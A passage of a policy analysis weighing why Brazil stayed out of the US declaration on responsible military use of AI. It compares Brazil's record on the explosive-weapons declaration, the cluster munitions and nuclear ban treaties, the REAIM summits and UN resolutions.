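Brazil joined the political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, so it does not oppose voluntary texts on principle. Ireland led the consultations on this declaration, which is meant to limit armed forces' use of bombs, rockets and artillery in towns and cities. Like the US declaration, it is not legally binding. Brazil appears on the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *List of endorsing states* (2022), dated 18 November 2022.

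Brazil also helped to shape the text. According to *Brazil*, a country profile by the Explosive Weapons Monitor, the country delivered a joint statement with seven other Latin American and Caribbean states at the first consultations in 2019. They wanted a commitment to avoid using explosive weapons with wide-area effects in populated areas. Brazil endorsed the final text even though it contained only a weaker request that states restrict or refrain from such use "as appropriate".

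Brazil almost certainly had no general objection to voluntary military declarations, because it was carrying out one on explosive weapons while staying out of the American one on AI. In January 2022 it told the Security Council that the explosive-weapons declaration should set common standards, promote policies that reduce the risk to civilians and help states to exchange good practice. American officials later used similar terms to recommend their own declaration. Brazil endorsed the explosive-weapons declaration under Bolsonaro, and Lula's government continued the work. It attended the first implementation conference in Norway in April 2024 and said that Brazil's national commission on humanitarian law would help to develop policies and plans.

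### Established forums

Brazil has openly objected to negotiating weapons treaties outside the CCW before. When CCW members could not agree to ban cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, Norway started separate negotiations known as the Oslo Process. These produced a treaty in 2008, which Brazil has not joined. In 2023, explaining its abstention on a UN resolution about that treaty, Brazil said that "a parallel negotiating process to the CCW" had not been consistent with strengthening the convention. It had preferred a CCW protocol that would ban the weapons gradually.

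Brazil gave this explanation at the same session of the First Committee where it explained its vote on autonomous weapons, around the time the first states endorsed the US declaration. Its diplomats evidently still cared about a procedural dispute more than fifteen years old. But Brazilian companies had made cluster munitions, so the government also had an industrial reason to stay out. The comparison is also imperfect because the Oslo Process produced a rival treaty on the same weapons, while the US declaration is not legally binding and leaves other talks open.

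Brazil has also helped to bypass a forum that works by consensus, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Conference had produced no treaty for two decades when a group of states including Brazil initiated a move to take a nuclear weapons ban to a UN conference that could vote. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Brazil* records that the country voted for the negotiating mandate, took part in the 2017 talks and voted to adopt the treaty. The treaty went to Brazil's Congress for ratification in 2018 but made no progress under Bolsonaro. Lula said in May 2023 that he hoped to ratify it soon, but a public hearing was still pending when the monitor reviewed that year.

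The nuclear ban came from a process within the United Nations. Brazil also joined the explosive-weapons declaration, which came from a process that Ireland led outside the UN, so it evidently does not object to every process outside the established forums.

Brazil's record better fits a narrower objection: it may stay out of an outside process when an established forum is already holding active talks on the same subject. Brazil avoided the Oslo Process on cluster munitions when the CCW had its own talks on them. The CCW was not negotiating rules on explosive weapons in towns, and the Conference on Disarmament was making no progress on nuclear weapons, so Brazil had little to protect in either case. In 2023 Brazil chaired an active expert group on autonomous weapons, and an American text that also covered those weapons could have looked like competition with the group.

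A rule like this is easy to find after the fact when there are so few cases. It also doesn't explain why Brazil would see a conflict when Austria and Ireland supported both texts.

### The declaration's content

More specifically, Brazil had reason to dislike the declaration because it sets no standard for human control over an attack. The November 2023 revision made this worse by dropping two phrases from the February text, which had asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of military AI and "human control and involvement" in decisions on using nuclear weapons. Removing the nuclear clause probably made the declaration more acceptable to some Latin American governments, but that clause was the only measure that called for human control.

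Some Brazilian commentary supports this explanation, though only indirectly. *Explorando a Diretiva dos Estados Unidos de 2023 sobre Autonomia*, an article in the journal of the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, criticised the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on which the declaration partly draws. The article argued that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a lower threshold than meaningful human control. Brazil's government made a similar argument in 2020.

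The article's other main criticism is less convincing. The 2023 directive replaced "human operator" with "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, and defined an operator as a "person". Since a company can be a person in American law, the article suggested that the change might eventually allow "bots controlling bots". But in ordinary usage, a person who operates a weapon is a human being. The article also praised much of the directive, including its limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate, its requirement for a new review when the algorithm changes, and its rules on auditing. A Brazilian critic of American policy could therefore still support a good deal of the declaration, which has its own measures on testing and auditing.

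Brazil's complaints about the cluster munitions treaty are also indirect evidence. Brazil said the treaty has "serious loopholes" because it allows munitions with sophisticated mechanisms that only a few countries with advanced defence industries can make. The ban does not cover some weapons with a small number of submunitions that can each detect a single target and disable themselves. Brazil thought this let the richest producers keep their weapons while others gave theirs up. It also criticised the clause that lets parties to the treaty join military operations with states outside it.

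Brazil could have seen a similar problem in the US declaration. If weapons count as responsible when they have rigorous testing, auditable software and well-trained staff, the states with the largest defence budgets can most easily afford to meet that standard and present their autonomous weapons as responsible. But unlike the cluster munitions treaty, which bans some weapons and exempts others, the declaration bans none, so it would not have required Brazil to give up a weapon that the United States could keep.

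Brazil has also accepted weak texts when it expected them to lead to stronger commitments. It endorsed the Dublin declaration after asking for a stronger text, and in September 2026 it was willing to negotiate from an expert group report that no longer included some provisions it wanted. The lack of a control standard in the US declaration might have mattered less to Brazil if the declaration had been a step towards a treaty, but the American position in 2023 gave Brazil little reason to expect one.

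### American leadership

Brazil's record on REAIM helps show whether it disliked the declaration's sponsor, the United States, or the approach itself, because the Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit. The REAIM Call to Action (2023) asked for safeguards and human oversight and said humans should remain responsible and accountable for decisions. It did not mention nuclear weapons and asked very little of governments, mostly further dialogue, research and exchanges of good practice.

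Brazil attended the REAIM summit but did not endorse the Call, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The 57 states that supported the Call included both the United States and China, so Brazil was not simply avoiding an American text or siding with China. Austria did not endorse the Call either but later joined the US declaration, so a government could stay out of the Call and still join the declaration.

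Brazil kept taking part in the discussions, joining the Latin American and Caribbean consultation in June 2024 ahead of the second summit, in Seoul. At least 61 states supported the summit's Blueprint for Action, but it is unclear whether Brazil was one of them. The text, reproduced in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), was closer to Brazil's position on control than the US declaration was. It called for appropriate human involvement, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". It also acknowledged the talks in Geneva and the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons.

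The Blueprint restored the nuclear wording that the United States had dropped, adding that it was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), a summary of consultations held in 2025, reports that this did not satisfy some Latin American states, which feared that any such reference could make nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Brazil may have shared this concern, since it belongs to the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone. But the concern can't explain why Brazil did not endorse the Call to Action, which had no nuclear wording.

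The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers of the 2026 summit's text, and Brazil is not among them either. Chile, Norway, Pakistan and Switzerland did endorse it, although none of them is known to have endorsed the US declaration. American sponsorship may have discouraged them from endorsing the US declaration, or they may have become more willing to accept voluntary rules after 2023.

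Brazil also does not avoid American initiatives in general. NASA's *List of the Signatories by Date* (2024) shows that Brazil signed the Artemis Accords in June 2021. The United States had launched these non-binding principles for space exploration the year before. Bolsonaro, who was then president, wanted closer relations with Washington than Lula did, but Brazil was still on the list in 2024. Mexico, Colombia and Uruguay had signed as well, Uruguay in February 2024, when the military AI declaration was also open to it. None of the three is a known endorser of that declaration. All four governments signed a US-led text on space, so they evidently had some further reason to stay out of the one on military AI.

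The strongest evidence that Brazil wanted distance from Washington is its work with BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and India. In July 2025, when Brazil held the chair, BRICS leaders met in Rio de Janeiro and called for global AI governance with the United Nations at its centre and a larger role for developing countries. That position is hard to reconcile with rules drafted by one government or a group of allies. But the leaders were mostly concerned with development and access to technology, and their statement had to satisfy all the members. The statement also came too late to show what Brazil was thinking in 2023, and Brazil had already made the case for the UN on its own at the Security Council in July of that year.

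Afina found both concerns in the consultations. Some participants worried about REAIM's Western leadership and possible double standards, while a significant number of states doubted that a forum outside the UN could sustain talks between governments. The report does not attribute these views to Brazil. The two concerns are hard to tell apart in practice, because sponsors of a UN proposal have to negotiate it with the other member states.

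The table compares the four explanations.

| Possible motive | What Brazil would have done | What Brazil did | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects voluntary texts | Stayed out of the explosive-weapons declaration | Helped to develop it and endorsed it in 2022 | Poor |
| Objects to bypassing established forums | Stayed out of all such processes | Avoided the Oslo Process and REAIM's 2023 and 2026 texts, but joined the Dublin declaration and the nuclear ban talks | Good if limited to subjects with active talks elsewhere |
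| Objects to the content | Asked for a control standard and rules that do not favour advanced producers | Asked for both in other settings, but has accepted weak texts | Plausible, on indirect evidence |
| Avoids US-led initiatives | Joined similar texts from other sponsors and avoided American ones | Stayed out of two REAIM texts and signed the Artemis Accords | Weak by itself |

### What a treaty would leave out

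Even the better explanations have to account for the difference in scope between the declaration and a treaty on autonomous weapons. An armed force might use AI to search satellite images for signs of an attack, and its commanders might act on a false alarm. The declaration's measures on testing and training would apply to that system, but the treaty would apply only if the system were part of an autonomous weapon.

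The declaration bans nothing, so neither it nor a treaty on autonomous weapons can replace the other. Brazil's preference for a treaty is therefore at most a partial explanation. It shows what Brazil wanted to do about autonomous weapons but not how it wanted to govern other military AI.

The UN General Assembly has since begun to address military AI more broadly. On 24 December 2024, it adopted resolution 79/239, on military AI and its consequences for peace and security, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The Netherlands and South Korea, the first two hosts of REAIM, had introduced it. A year later, the Assembly adopted a successor, resolution 80/58, with only ten states voting against or abstaining. Brazil very probably voted for both, but this is an inference from the vote totals. If it did, it supported a UN discussion of much the same subject as the REAIM texts it had declined to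 endorse, with the same main sponsors. That would favour the explanation based on forums over the one based on Western leadership.

For over a year after the declaration opened for endorsement, Brazil had no UN resolution on military AI as a whole that it could support instead. During that time, it could have endorsed the declaration for the uses of AI that the Geneva talks did not cover.

Brazil seems to have given military AI as a whole less attention than autonomous weapons. In October 2025 the Permanent Representative of Brazil (2025) named the responsible use of AI in the military domain among the topics for that year's First Committee, but both draft resolutions that Brazil announced in the same speech were on nuclear weapons. Brazil also does not appear to have sent its views for the secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI, although it had contributed to a joint submission for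 the previous year's report on autonomous weapons.

Brazil may therefore have stayed out of the declaration partly because military AI beyond autonomous weapons was not a priority. Some governments told the 2025 consultations that they could not endorse a REAIM text before they had a national policy on military AI. Others had no ministry clearly responsible for the subject, or preferred to use their limited staff time on UN talks. Afina observed that many states that did not endorse the Blueprint kept attending the consultations. Brazil has experienced arms-control diplomats, so a lack of capacity alone is unlikely to explain its absence. But its foreign and defence ministries would still have had to agree that the declaration was worth joining, and nothing in Brazil's public record shows that either pressed for it.
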